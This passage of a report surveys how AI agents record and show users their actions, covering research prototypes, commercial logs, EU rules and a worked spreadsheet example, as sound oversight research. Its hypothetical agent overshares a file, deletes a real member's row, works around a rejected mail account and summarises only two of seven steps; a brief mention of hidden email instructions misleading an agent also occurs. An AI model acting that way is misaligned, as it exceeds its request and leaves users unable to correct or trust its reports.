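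Other research supports the point about approvals. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems record permissions less consistently than inputs, outputs and running times. Their explanation is that a program can observe an operation directly, but someone has to deliberately link it to the permission that allowed it. VibeTrace records permission requests as a separate kind of action, so making this link is feasible.

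### Starting again is not undoing

Of the six tools, VibeTrace has the most convenient way to return to an earlier step. In Yan and colleagues' case studies, one user had asked for an app that suggests meals, but disliked the colours and style the agent chose without consulting him. He selected the step just before the agent began building, told the agent to settle the design with him first, and let it continue from there. He didn't have to repeat the earlier discussion of features, and the diagram kept the abandoned version as a greyed-out branch next to the new one.

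This lets the user redirect the agent without repeating good work, but Yan and colleagues don't describe any way to reverse effects outside the coding project. If the agent had emailed the design to a client at step 12, the user could start a new branch at step 11, but the client would still have the email. The greyed-out branch might even mislead a non-expert, who could reasonably think grey means those actions no longer have any effect.

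AgentGUI can save a desk and later restore it, including the files in its workspace. This is closer to a real undo, but Zhao and colleagues offer it as a way to move and share an agent's work, and it cannot retract a message or a payment. Developers can often accept these limits because they have other ways to recover, such as the backups and version control that one practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* relied on. A history for people without these safeguards would have to show which changes can be reversed and let them reverse those changes.

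### Layers and causes are worth reusing

Designers can still build on these tools. The three layers of DiLLS would suit a lay user if the top layer described consequences ("shared one folder, sent one email") instead of the agent's plan. On most days she could read only that layer, and open the lower ones when something looked odd. Yan and colleagues observed that even expert users read selectively. They typically started from the conversation, used the overview to find the relevant part of the run, and only then opened the details.

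Tracing causes is also useful to both groups. Developers trace an event back to find a bug. A lay user could trace a new program on her computer back to the add-on that requested it, which would answer one of the questions Peng and Li's interviewees raised. The links would have to end at something she recognises, such as her own request or a web page, rather than an internal event.

The same record could serve both engineers and customers. Wang and colleagues describe a system called VCC that converts a raw trace into one common form and derives several views from it. A product could similarly generate a technical view for its engineers and a plain one for its customers, with each plain sentence linked to the entries behind it. The links matter because, as Wang and colleagues point out, such summaries can depend on a model's interpretation. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users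 of coding agents, and participants questioned the reliability of summaries written by the agent and preferred displays based on observable actions.

Existing tools could therefore be reused where the problem is vocabulary or emphasis, because a new view of the same trace could correct both. The case for reuse is weaker for approvals, lasting changes and undo. If the software didn't record an approval, any later account of it would be a guess, and redesigning the display can't restore an earlier version of a file if that version wasn't saved.

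### Experts want better records too

Developers also lack some of what they need. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, combined interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. When the survey asked what they would like to see or control, 57.9% chose persistent information or audit logs (apparently 62 of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions), and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. One interviewee wished for "everything to always be logged somewhere", and another imagined a map of the folders and files that the agent had visited.

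These wishes resemble those of Peng and Li's less technical participants, and the reasons are similar. Of the 115 practitioners, 62.6% doubted whether agents were taking the actions they claimed to take. One interviewee found the history of operations hard to validate, another said the agent's reasoning disappeared once the final answer arrived, and a third could not tell what the subordinate agents were doing in the background. Yet 73% of those surveyed said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, so people may want a better record even when they feel confident.

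The survey is limited evidence of demand. Participants were volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and online communities about AI agents, and they chose from a list of options the researchers had written. Choosing an audit log from a list takes much less effort than reading one. In the same survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. If so many people who can read a trace sometimes fail to review it fully, a company that only opened its existing logs to all customers could expect very few of them to find the line that matters.

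## What do the agents that people use today show them afterwards?

Most agents keep the conversation in which the user gave the task, and the user can reopen it later. More detailed records exist, but the agents' makers mainly offer them to administrators at large organisations. OpenAI's help pages for its general-purpose agent don't describe a list of what the agent changed or an undo button.

These products change quickly. By September 2026, OpenAI had discontinued ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator. Its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now sends users to ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes Work as an agent for longer tasks that end in a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. Work can use a browser on a remote computer, as OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains.

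Anthropic's closest equivalent is Claude Cowork. The company announced new records of Cowork sessions in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* (August 2026). Organisations use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. The news site Libnanews has summarised Microsoft's documentation of Copilot Studio's logs.

The table compares the products on the same questions. "Not stated" means the documentation used for the entry doesn't mention a feature, so the product may still have it. The table does not include Google's Gemini agents or OpenClaw.

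| Question | ChatGPT agent (discontinued) | ChatGPT Work | Claude Cowork | Copilot Studio agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a record survive the run? | Yes: chat, browsing history and screenshots | Yes: the chat, and each run of a scheduled task | Yes: the conversation | Yes: an activity log |
| Who produces it? | The agent and the software | The agent writes in the chat; software records not stated | In the administrators' transcript, the agent's responses appear with its tool calls | The software, with screenshots in some configurations |
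| Does it list what the agent touched? | Pages visited | Not stated | Tool calls, in the administrators' transcript | Steps; a list of changed items is not stated |
| Does it give the permission for each action? | Not stated | Not stated; settings show current permissions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Does it show what remains? | Scheduled tasks, on a separate page | Saved sign-ins and scheduled tasks, on separate pages | Not stated | Not stated |
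| Does it offer undo? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for the log; Excel keeps earlier versions of some files |
| Who can see it? | The user; administrators' logs left out the actions | The user; administrators on Enterprise and Edu plans get logs | The user; compliance teams on Enterprise plans get transcripts | Not stated |
| Source and date | OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI, October and November 2026 | Anthropic, March and August 2026 | Libnanews, undated |

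### What the user finds in the conversation

A user of ChatGPT Work can start a task, close her computer and come back when it is done. She follows progress in the conversation and later finds the chat in a list of recent ones. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Work. A More Capable ChatGPT for Education*, the agent returns its outputs with open questions and decisions that still need a person. The woman who wanted to send her receipts to her accountant might learn this way that one was missing. But she might not learn that the agent had opened the folder to anyone with the link, because the agent would not list that as an open question.

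OpenAI also advises users to check the result and its sources before relying on it. This helps with doubtful facts in a report, but it would not reveal most side effects, since a run can reach its goal and still cause them.

OpenAI was more specific about the evidence that ChatGPT agent left. The agent took screenshots of its browser window to see web pages, and these stayed in the conversation, along with its browsing history, until the user deleted the chat. Users could compare what the agent wrote with a picture of the page. For the newer cloud browser, OpenAI tells users to check screenshots but doesn't say how long they remain available, so it's unclear whether users still have as much evidence as before.

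Agents that work in the user's own browser can leave visible traces there. Anthropic said in March 2026 that Claude in Chrome, its browser extension, puts the tabs it opens into a separate coloured group. This helps a user tell the agent's tabs from her own, but an open tab doesn't show what the agent typed or clicked in it.

In ChatGPT Work, the display most like an action history is the one for scheduled tasks. Users can review every run in the Scheduled tab, according to OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks*. Some tasks start when something happens, such as an email arriving, and for these OpenAI shows the trigger, the condition and the instructions. A user who finds that her agent worked overnight can learn from these details what started the run, but not why the agent took each action. If the email contained hidden instructions that misled the agent, the display would correctly show the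 email as the trigger, but the user might still not know which actions came from those instructions.

### What the settings show

ChatGPT Work keeps permission information separate from the record of a run. By default, it asks before visiting a new website. The user can instead let it approve addresses that seem safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. The user can also allow or block individual sites. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes similar controls in the desktop app, including a list of apps that ChatGPT may always use.

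These screens show what the agent is currently allowed to do. If a user allowed a website in March and blocked it in June, the settings would not show what the agent did there in between. Users approve single actions elsewhere. OpenAI designed the cloud browser to ask for confirmation in the chat before a payment, booking or other step that would be hard to reverse. The chat probably preserves the user's answer, but OpenAI doesn't describe any record that links an answer to the action it allowed. Kekatos and colleagues found the same gap in τ-bench.

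What a task leaves behind is also scattered across different places. The cloud browser stays signed in to a website after a task, so later tasks can use the account until the sign-in expires. To end the sign-in earlier, the user has to find the saved cookies, the small files that keep her signed in, under Settings > Cloud browser > Browser data. Standing tasks appear under Scheduled. Disconnecting an app stops future access to it, but OpenAI notes that older conversations still contain the data they used, and the user must delete those conversations separately.

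Each of these screens shows part of what is still there now, which a trace shows badly. But the user must know that all of them exist, and none would show the accountant's folder, because that setting belongs to the storage service. The ChatGPT desktop app also has an optional feature called Computer History, which is meant to help ChatGPT find things the user worked on earlier. From its name, she could mistake it for a record of what the agent did on the computer.

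### Administrators get the more detailed records

In March 2026, Anthropic said that Cowork stored conversation history on the user's computer and that its activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which organisations use to retrieve records for audits and legal cases. It advised organisations that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work.

In August, Anthropic closed part of this gap. The Compliance API now returns a transcript of each Cowork session, including the user's prompts, the agent's responses, the contents of its tool calls, times and the user's identity. The feature is in beta and available only to Enterprise customers. Anthropic warns that it captures transcripts of sessions on members' machines only while the Compliance API is on, and that missing transcripts can't be recovered later.

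Through a second route, administrators can see which folders users have connected to Cowork. Anthropic includes the folder paths in a stream of technical events, which it sends only if an administrator sets up a destination for it. Which folders Cowork could reach is also one of the first things a home user would want to know.

OpenAI similarly limits its equivalent to Enterprise and Edu customers, according to its *Compliance API documentation*. Access requires a special administrator's key, and the logs last 30 days unless the organisation copies them. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work*, a guide from July 2026, reports that the logs contain prompts and responses but no files, actions or tool calls. Harmonic sells security products, so it benefits if customers think the built-in logs are inadequate. But OpenAI itself said much the same about ChatGPT agent, whose individual actions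 did not appear in the compliance logs. The user had screenshots of the agent's work, so she could see more than her employer's administrator could.

The makers have practical reasons for serving administrators first. Large customers pay for audit records, may need them by law, and employ people who can read them. Giving everyone the same access would help non-experts very little, because a session transcript is a trace rather than a readable history. But since these records exist, the makers have less reason to say that they lack the information for a readable history. For example, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists details of runs, schedules, triggers and calls to connected apps among the data that OpenAI can store about agents that organisations build in ChatGPT.

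### Evidence in the file and the mailbox

If the agent's own record is incomplete, a user can look at the things it worked on. Libnanews recommends this even where a detailed log exists, because a log describes how the agent worked, while the file shows what changed. Its example is an association that asks an agent to tidy the dates in a table of membership payments. The agent may replace a formula with its last result, which leaves the total correct at first but wrong after the next update. Someone has to compare the new file with the original to detect this.

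Similarly, a confirmation prompt can show that the user agreed to send an email, but she has to open her mailbox to find out whether it was sent or is still a draft. If an agent stops halfway through sorting files, she should check the folder before restarting the agent, because a second attempt could create duplicates.

This kind of checking is reliable but laborious. The user has to know which services the agent used, and many of those services keep records only under certain conditions. Excel's online version history, for example, covers files stored on Microsoft's OneDrive or SharePoint, but a copy on the user's own disk doesn't automatically have the same protection. Copilot Studio's log offers a map of the agent's activity and a more detailed transcript, but whether the transcript includes screenshots depends partly on the organisation's settings.

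Programmers get much more help from the same companies. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* explains how users of its code editor can, in some configurations, keep or undo an agent's edits one at a time, by file or all at once. OpenAI's Codex also has a pane that shows users what changed in their projects. These features are comparatively easy to build because the edits are in files that version control already tracks. There is no such common record for an agent that sends emails and changes account settings, so neglect isn't the only reason its users get less help.

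### Six interface patterns that regulators could require

If companies don't provide a usable history voluntarily, governments could require one. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating what agents display, and notes that several countries already do this for other software, for example by requiring an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Such a rule would also force companies to collect any required information that their systems don't already record.

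To find out what such rules might cover, they examined 22 publicly available agents that worked in several steps and used tools. Three of the researchers divided up the analysis. They read papers, watched demonstrations, tried the systems where they could, and took screenshots of individual interface elements. They then labelled the screenshots, grouped them by function and discussed the groups in weekly meetings, which led to six patterns:

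- Visible thoughts, plans and actions: the user can follow the agent's steps live or read them later.
- Control transfer: she can interrupt the agent or take over the task herself.
- Watch mode: on sensitive websites, the agent requires her supervision and captures less information.
- Custom rules: she decides how the agent should act and when it must ask.
- Editable memory: she can see, correct and delete what the agent has stored about her.
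- Visible sandbox: the interface shows that the agent works in an isolated area and whether that isolation is intact.

The first pattern comes closest to an action history, and editable memory deals with one kind of data that the agent leaves behind. None of the six patterns lists the changes made to the user's files and accounts. Rollback appears only as an unsolved design question about what should happen after a user interrupts the agent. The patterns can also conflict. Operator and ChatGPT agent stopped taking screenshots in watch mode. This protected private information but would also have left a gap in any screenshot-based history, possibly while the agent was on a banking site.

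Feng and colleagues describe what designers have built, but they did not test the patterns on anyone, so the study doesn't show what helps users. They also don't report how many of the 22 systems had each pattern. The sample mixes research prototypes with commercial products, and six of the systems are for coding.

The researchers recommend that regulators start with the patterns that companies have the least reason to adopt. Many developers already show an agent's thoughts because users like to see them, but few show whether a sandbox is intact. By this standard, a list of unrequested changes should be a high priority, since it would show users the product's mistakes. The researchers also want rules for the popular patterns, because a company could drop one for convenience or after a test on its customers.

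### How much detail to show

Feng and colleagues identify two difficulties with showing users an agent's thoughts, plans and actions. The displayed reasoning may not match what actually drove the agent, and it is hard to choose how much detail to show. With too little, the user cannot oversee the agent, and with too much, she is overwhelmed and the product becomes harder to use. They do not say how much detail is right.

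The right amount of detail probably differs between tasks and users, since participants in Shome and colleagues' study disagreed about how much they wanted to see. Copilot Studio offers two levels, a map and a transcript, so it doesn't need one amount of detail that suits everyone, but somebody still has to choose what goes in the shorter one.

This makes a legal requirement difficult to write. If a rule required actions to be visible, a company could comply by showing the line "Worked on your files" or 400 lines of tool calls. The woman would not have learned about her folder from either. A rule that required particular facts to be shown, such as everyone who gained access to something, would be easier to check and harder to satisfy with a useless display.

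### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. A personal agent that sorts receipts or books restaurants would not normally fall into this category.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer (whoever uses the system professionally) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 21 requires the provider to give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request. None of these articles gives ordinary users a right to a copy of the logs, or to a version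 they can understand.

The duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that the EU had moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

When an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems, Article 86 gives anyone significantly affected the right to ask for an explanation of the system's role. That could help someone who was refused a loan, but not someone whose own agent has changed her settings.

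The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer for ordinary users. Article 15 lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which could include stored conversations with an agent and perhaps records of its actions. But it doesn't require the company to record those actions.

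## What should an action history record?

AgentTrace, a mockup by Peng and Li, is a detailed proposal for what a company would have to record. It is a different system from *AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework for developers. The mockup's screens draw on a structured event format that Peng and Li modelled on the traces of real agents. They assume that an agent's software can supply a log of actions, a list of changes to files and settings, and background information such as which add-on was involved and whether the user had given approval.

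### A treasurer's spreadsheet

Suppose the treasurer of a sports club tells an agent, "Tidy the membership sheet and remind anyone who hasn't paid." The agent takes seven steps.

1. It opens the shared spreadsheet, Members 2026, which has 86 rows.
2. It installs a mail add-on with access to all her mail.
3. It deletes three "duplicate" rows. Two are duplicates, but the third belongs to a second member called Maria Lopez.
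4. It replaces the formulas in the Balance due column with fixed values.
5. It sends 12 reminders, each with a link to the sheet. One goes to Tom Becker, who paid in cash, as the treasurer had written in the notes column.
6. It opens the file to anyone with the link, so that the link in the reminders works.
7. It schedules the same reminder for every Monday.

Then the agent writes, "I've tidied the membership sheet and sent the reminders." The treasurer might not learn about the deleted member until Maria Lopez asks why she is no longer on the list.

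### Five kinds of record

AgentTrace divides a run into five kinds of record. The last column applies them to step 2.

| Record | What it holds | The mail add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Action: a single operation | Time or position in the sequence, type, status, relation to the task | 19:03; installation; succeeded; preparation for the reminders |
| Resource: anything the agent touched | Files, folders, settings, browser data, passwords, programs, websites, network connections, people it contacted | The add-on and her mailbox |
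| Authority: the conditions under which the agent acted | Tool; where it ran (her computer, an isolated area or a remote machine); account; approval; whether an add-on was involved | Installation tool; remote machine; her account; a setting from September that lets the agent install add-ons |
| Trigger: what led to the action | The user's request, an add-on's setup steps, a tool's reply, a web page or document, a stored memory, or the agent's own next step | The agent's own next step, because it had no way to send mail |
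| Persistence delta: a change that remains | Installed programs, changed files, saved settings, scheduled tasks, running services, stored passwords | The add-on and its access to her mail |

Recording authority separately from trigger is especially useful. In step 6, the authority was the treasurer's own account, which can share the file with anyone. The trigger was the agent's plan to put a link in the reminders. A record of authority alone would make the step look legitimate, even though the treasurer never asked for it. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends that permission systems separate an agent's permissions from the user's request.

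Persistence deltas fit the treasurer's case less well. Peng and Li's examples mostly concern the machine or setup where the agent worked, such as installed packages and background services. The 12 reminders are now in other people's mailboxes, and the file's new access setting is stored with an online storage service. Both remain after the run, so a history for everyday users would need a definition broad enough to include them.

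### Five views and the questions they answer

AgentTrace displays these records in five linked views.

| View | What it shows | Question it answers | What the treasurer would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task timeline | Steps in order, each combining several smaller operations that the user can open | What happened overall? | Seven steps, where the agent's summary mentioned two |
| Resource touch map | Everything the agent touched, grouped by type or sensitivity | What did it touch? | Her mailbox as well as the sheet |
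| Permission and authority history | Tool, environment, account and approval for each major step | What allowed it to do that? | A setting from September allowed the add-on |
| Action provenance inspector | The most relevant cause of each step | Why did it take this step? | It opened the file to make the link in the reminders work |
| Persistent change summary | Changes that outlast the task, with a short note on why each matters | What do I need to clean up? | The add-on, the open link, the Monday reminder and the altered sheet |

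Peng and Li also want users to be able to ask "What looked risky?" No view is dedicated to this question, but the timeline can emphasise particular steps.

Unlike a settings page, the permission history shows which permissions applied at the time of each action. Peng and Li included it because their interviewees often confused what an agent could do in principle with what it was allowed to do in a given session.

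The provenance inspector is meant to give the user enough information to understand a step or become suspicious of it, but not to explain fully why the agent acted. Some people who tried the prototype found this view less intuitive than the others because the user's own request, an add-on's setup steps and the agent's follow-on planning were hard to tell apart. Plainer labels might help, such as "You asked for this", "The add-on required this" and "The agent decided this".

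### Two events as software records them

The raw material for these views looks very different. Here is how a developer's log might record the deletion in step 3, using the format in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*:

```
time:                    2026-10-01T19:04:11Z
gen_ai.operation.name:   execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name:        delete_rows
gen_ai.tool.type:        function
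gen_ai.tool.call.id:     call_0031
```

This entry doesn't show which rows the agent deleted. The format has fields for a tool's arguments and its result, but a developer must switch them on, partly because they may contain sensitive information. With those fields on, the entry might list rows 18, 41 and 67, but after the deletion those numbers belong to other members. The software can tell the treasurer who is missing only if it saved the contents of the rows before the agent deleted them.

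*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes separate measures for whether the relevant actions appear in the log and whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct what happened. A log can score well on the first measure but badly on the second. The paper uses "covered but not recoverable" to describe an action that appears in the log without enough fields to reconstruct it.

The storage service keeps its own record. In the format of Google's *Drive Activity API data model*, step 6 would look roughly like this:

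```
{
  "primaryActionDetail": { "permissionChange": {
    "addedPermissions": [
      { "role": "VIEWER", "allowDiscovery": false, "anyone": {} } ] } },
  "actors":  [ { "user": { "knownUser": { "personName": "people/1184" } } } ],
  "targets": [ { "driveItem": { "name": "items/7f3c", "title": "Members 2026", "file": {} } } ],
  "timestamp": { "seconds": "1790881620" }
}
```

According to Google's *PermissionChange*, "anyone" includes people who aren't logged in, and "allowDiscovery" determines whether they can find the file without a link. The entry is precise about who gained access, but it presumably lists the treasurer as the person who gave it, because the agent worked through her account. The format also has no field for the reason for the change. It would help even less with steps 3 and 4. In Google's example, an edit to a file appears as an empty field, so both steps would show only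 that somebody edited Members 2026.

A product would therefore have to combine the two records to build a history. The agent's log can connect the deletion to the task, and the storage service can confirm who has access to the file. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that would make this easier. It links each tool call to the session, the step in the agent's plan and the permission token the agent used, so an investigator could look up every action taken under one permission.

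The software must also save these links while the agent works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, notes that without them, a later auditor can inspect only the current state and has to guess what caused an earlier action.

### From technical events to plain language

In *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)*, user-experience researcher Victor Yocco recommends describing an agent's work with an action word, the specific item and any limits that apply. Instead of "Searching for flights", an agent would report that it is scanning prices on two named airlines for flights under $600. Yocco's advice is for messages that appear while an agent works, and the article includes no test of it.

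The formula also works in the past tense. "Cleaned up the data" becomes "Deleted 3 rows from Members 2026 because their names matched other rows". The reason is the most valuable part, because the treasurer knows the club has two members called Maria Lopez and can see at once that the rule was wrong.

Plain wording for permissions sometimes exists already. Google publishes a short description next to the technical code for each Gmail permission. The description of the broadest permission reads "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail," while that of a narrower one reads "Send email on your behalf." If a history showed both sentences, the treasurer could see that the add-on has far more access than the reminders required.

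An action history should describe the consequences of a change, because simple words are not always enough. "Replaced the formulas in column F with values" contains no jargon, but someone who rarely uses formulas would not know what it means for her. A clearer entry would be "The Balance due column no longer changes when you enter a payment."

Some consequences come from several steps together. The Monday reminder goes to everyone with a balance due, but the balances no longer change, so members who pay this week will still get a reminder next week. Neither step 4 nor step 7 shows this alone. For such cases, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes a single statement of the combined effect, with links to the events behind it. The statement leaves the user to decide whether the effect is acceptable. The researchers designed it for approval prompts. In their test with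 80 people, those who saw combined statements approved fewer unsafe actions than those who saw the same facts in time order, but the difference was uncertain and may be zero.

A history also has to group repeated actions, or the 12 reminders would fill the screen. Google's activity records, for example, can combine the moves of two files from one folder to another into a single entry. Repetition is common in automated work. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 24% of 10,803 public templates for n8n, a tool that connects apps into automatic workflows, contained at least one loop, and only 17% were a simple sequence of steps. But the entry "Sent 12 reminders" hides the one that went to Tom Becker. The software can't confirm that he paid, but it can detect that only his row has a payment note and list him separately.

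### The finished history, from overview to detail

Wu and colleagues use earlier research on agents to derive three principles for presenting a run. Users should get an overview and be able to check individual steps when they need to. They should be able to trace each step to the actions and intermediate results behind it. Designers should be selective about what they show, because more visible detail takes more effort to read. Their prototype, Trace2Flow, gives the overview as a graph of the completed run, and users select a step to see its inputs and outputs.

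The treasurer's overview should probably start with what is different now, rather than the timeline that Peng and Li suggest, because she has to deal with the changes whatever order they happened in. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly recommends that displays for users put consequential steps and the current state first. Her overview could look like this.

> Thursday 1 October, 19:02 to 19:09. You asked: "Tidy the membership sheet and remind anyone who hasn't paid."

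| What is different now | Did you ask for this? |
|---|---|
| Anyone with the link can read Members 2026, including every member's email address and balance. The 12 reminders contain the link. | No |
| A mail add-on can read, send and permanently delete all your email. | No. The agent installed it to send the reminders |
| A reminder goes out every Monday at 9:00. The next one is on 5 October. | No. You did not mention a weekly reminder |
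| The Balance due column no longer changes when you enter a payment. People who pay will still get the Monday reminder. | Unclear. The agent treated this as tidying |
| The sheet has three fewer rows. One deleted row differs from the row the agent matched it to. | Unclear. The agent treated this as tidying |
| Gmail accepted 12 reminders. Nobody has checked whether they arrived. One recipient, Tom Becker, has a payment note. | Yes |

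The overview quotes her request word for word so she can compare it with the right-hand column. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends quoting the request this way in approval prompts. The right-hand column needs an "unclear" option because "tidy" might or might not include deleting rows, and the software shouldn't decide that for her.

Opening the fifth line would show the rows themselves.

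| Deleted row | Row that stayed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Weiss, joined 2021 | Anna Weiss, joined 2021 | None |
| Paul Grant, joined 2023 | Paul Grant, joined 2023 | None |
| Maria Lopez, joined 2019 | Maria Lopez, joined 2024 | Joining year and email address |

Below the rows, the history would show the reason ("The agent matched rows by name") and the authority ("Your account can edit this sheet. The agent did not ask you separately"). She could click again to open the log entries and send them to someone with technical knowledge.

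This layout uses all five of AgentTrace's records but groups them by change, so she can find everything about a change in one place. Peng and Li's separate views would work better for other questions, such as which items in her mailbox the agent touched. Neither their study nor Wu and colleagues' compared opening screens, so the order here is based on reasoning and on what interviewees requested.

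### Data that the agent read or passed on

Step 1 doesn't appear in the overview because opening the sheet changed nothing. AgentTrace would record it as an action and list the sheet among the resources, but it has no dedicated field for what information the agent took from a resource or where that information went. The treasurer could learn that the add-on had access to her mail, but might not learn whether it had read any.

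An agent can disclose data just by reading it. The harness sends the results of each tool call to the model, so if the model runs on a company's servers, the members' details left the treasurer's computer as soon as the agent read the sheet.

The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tracks information by linking each file an agent creates to everything the agent read to make it. When someone later sends or shares that file, the monitor can trace it back to those sources. It deliberately errs on the side of caution by keeping every source, even if the agent copied from only one. A history based on these links could correctly record that the agent used the membership sheet to make the reminders, but not that each reminder contained other members' data.

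Recording what an agent read also creates a privacy problem, because a full record would be a second copy of the sensitive data. OpenTelemetry leaves out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default, partly for this reason. It also lets developers store the contents elsewhere, under separate access controls, and keep only a reference in the log. For most of what the agent reads, the treasurer would need only a description, such as "Read the names, email addresses and balances of 86 members". But the software has to keep the contents of anything the agent deletes or overwrites.

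### Failed attempts

AgentTrace gives each action a status, so it can record failures, but none of its five views focuses on them. Suppose that before step 2 the agent had tried to send the reminders through the club's own mail account, and the account had rejected the attempt. The attempt would have left no lasting change, but a record of it would show the treasurer why the agent installed an add-on and that it had worked around a rejection.

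A task can also partly fail. Yocco advises against a single "failed" message and suggests listing the result of each part, for example that the agent booked the flight and the hotel but found no rental car. The user then only has to deal with the car. Similarly, if Gmail had rejected two of the 12 reminders, the treasurer would need those two names. She would also need to know whether the agent had tried again, because a second attempt might have sent some members two reminders.

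Yocco also wants messages to show whether a tool or the agent itself failed, so that users don't lose trust in the agent when an outside service is down. The distinction is useful, but his reason for it serves the product more than the user. The treasurer mainly needs to know whether to wait, try again or send the reminders herself.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and calls on developers to log plans the agent considered and rejected, and to give users an interface for inspecting what it did. Rejected plans could help an investigator after a serious incident, but they would clutter the treasurer's overview, so they belong in the lowest layer.

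### Assumptions

Two of the agent's mistakes came from assuming that two rows with the same name meant the same person, and that anyone with a balance due had not paid. AgentTrace has no record type for assumptions. The closest thing it records is what triggered each action. For the deletion, that would be "You asked the agent to tidy the sheet", which is accurate but doesn't reveal the mistake.

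Assumptions are hard to record because the software around the agent can't observe them. It can log that the agent deleted row 67, but not that the agent believed the row was a duplicate. Only the agent can give that reason, and its explanation may not match what led to the deletion. A history should therefore label this explanation as the agent's and put observed facts next to it, such as the different joining years in the two rows.

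Developers could make the agent state the rule it is following when it acts, for example by building a deletion tool that requires a reason. This would be most worthwhile when the agent selects some items from many, such as rows to delete or people to email, because one wrong rule can affect every item.

The agent's rule must also stay available after the run. Yocco reports that the insurance professionals he studied judged an AI system entirely by its final result. In his example, a user who expects a price between $500 and $600 accepts $550 at once. If the system returns $900 and the explanation has disappeared with the progress display, the user recalculates the price by hand and by then cares only whether the figure is right. The treasurer would probably also ignore the matching rule until they noticed a missing member, so the history has to keep it until then.

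### Outcomes that the agent could not confirm

A successful tool call often means only that another service accepted a request. Gmail may accept a reminder that then bounces or lands in spam. Peng and Li don't list the possible values of AgentTrace's status field, so we can't tell how it would show this. If the only values were "succeeded" and "failed", the 12 reminders would count as successes whether or not they arrived.

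Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, says that agents should explain their actions, how they coordinate and their uncertainty. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* shows how to record uncertainty. Its monitor classifies a proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown, and uses "unknown" whenever the evidence is incomplete, so missing evidence never counts as proof of safety. For an email, an action history could similarly separate "accepted by Gmail", "arrived" and "not known".

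If a history calls something confirmed, it should name who or what confirmed it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* objects to "verified" as a claim on its own and asks for the checker, the evidence and how independent the checker was of the agent. For the treasurer, "Google Drive shows that the file is open to anyone with the link, checked at 19:09" would meet most of that standard. It also gives the time of the check, which she needs because someone may have changed the setting since.

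## How can a history show which actions were risky?

A complete history may contain hundreds of accurate entries, only a few of which need the user's attention. To pick those out, the software needs a definition of risk that matches what she would care about. The definition should cover what harm the action could do, who would suffer it, whether it went beyond her request, and whether she can reverse it, because none of these is enough on its own.

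| Action | Possible harm | Who would suffer it | Did she ask for it? | Can she reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the receipts folder to anyone with the link | Strangers read her bank details | She would | No | She can close the folder, but not recall copies |
| Paid the electricity bill | The wrong amount leaves her account | She would | Yes | Only if the company refunds it |
| Moved her holiday photographs | She can't find them | She would | No | Yes |
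| Emailed a colleague's private number to a client | Unwanted calls | The colleague | No | No |

If the history marked only actions the user hadn't asked for, it would flag the photographs but not a mistake in the payment. Marking only harm to her would leave out harm to the colleague.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents take risk into account, rates the intensity of a harm separately from its scale. Leaked passwords are a more intense harm than a scheduling error, even if both went out in one message to one person. The framework also rates whether anyone could have stopped the action beforehand. This rating helps decide what an agent may do alone, but it should count for little in a history, because a deleted file is gone whether the agent had the user's approval or didn't ask.

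### How experts sorted the effects of phone actions

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2025), in *From Interaction to Impact*, developed a taxonomy of the effects that actions on a phone can have. They first drafted five broad headings, including the user's intent and reversibility. They held four one-hour workshops with 12 experts in language models, AI safety and user interfaces, all from one large technology company. The experts imagined a voice assistant acting for them while their hands and eyes were busy, discussed which actions they would want to confirm, and proposed changes to the draft. The final taxonomy has 10 general and 35 specific categories.

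The experts added several things that a history could easily omit, including effects on other people and effects that appear only later. One expert had accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and didn't notice at first, although it affected her learning for a long time. The experts also added whether the user can tell that an action worked. Someone who tries to turn off the garden watering from a phone may not learn that the command failed until the water bill arrives.

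Existing collections of phone actions consisted mostly of harmless browsing. Annotators rated only 7.8% of the sampled actions in one collection and 1.9% in another as having at least a moderate impact. So Zhang and colleagues had 15 people use a remote phone with test accounts to record actions that they wouldn't want an agent to take alone. They made 250 recordings, of which 209 were complete enough to use. Annotators rated the impact as minimal if an agent could act without asking, moderate if they would want to confirm first, and significant if they would want to do it themselves. About 27% were minimal, 49% moderate and 24% significant.

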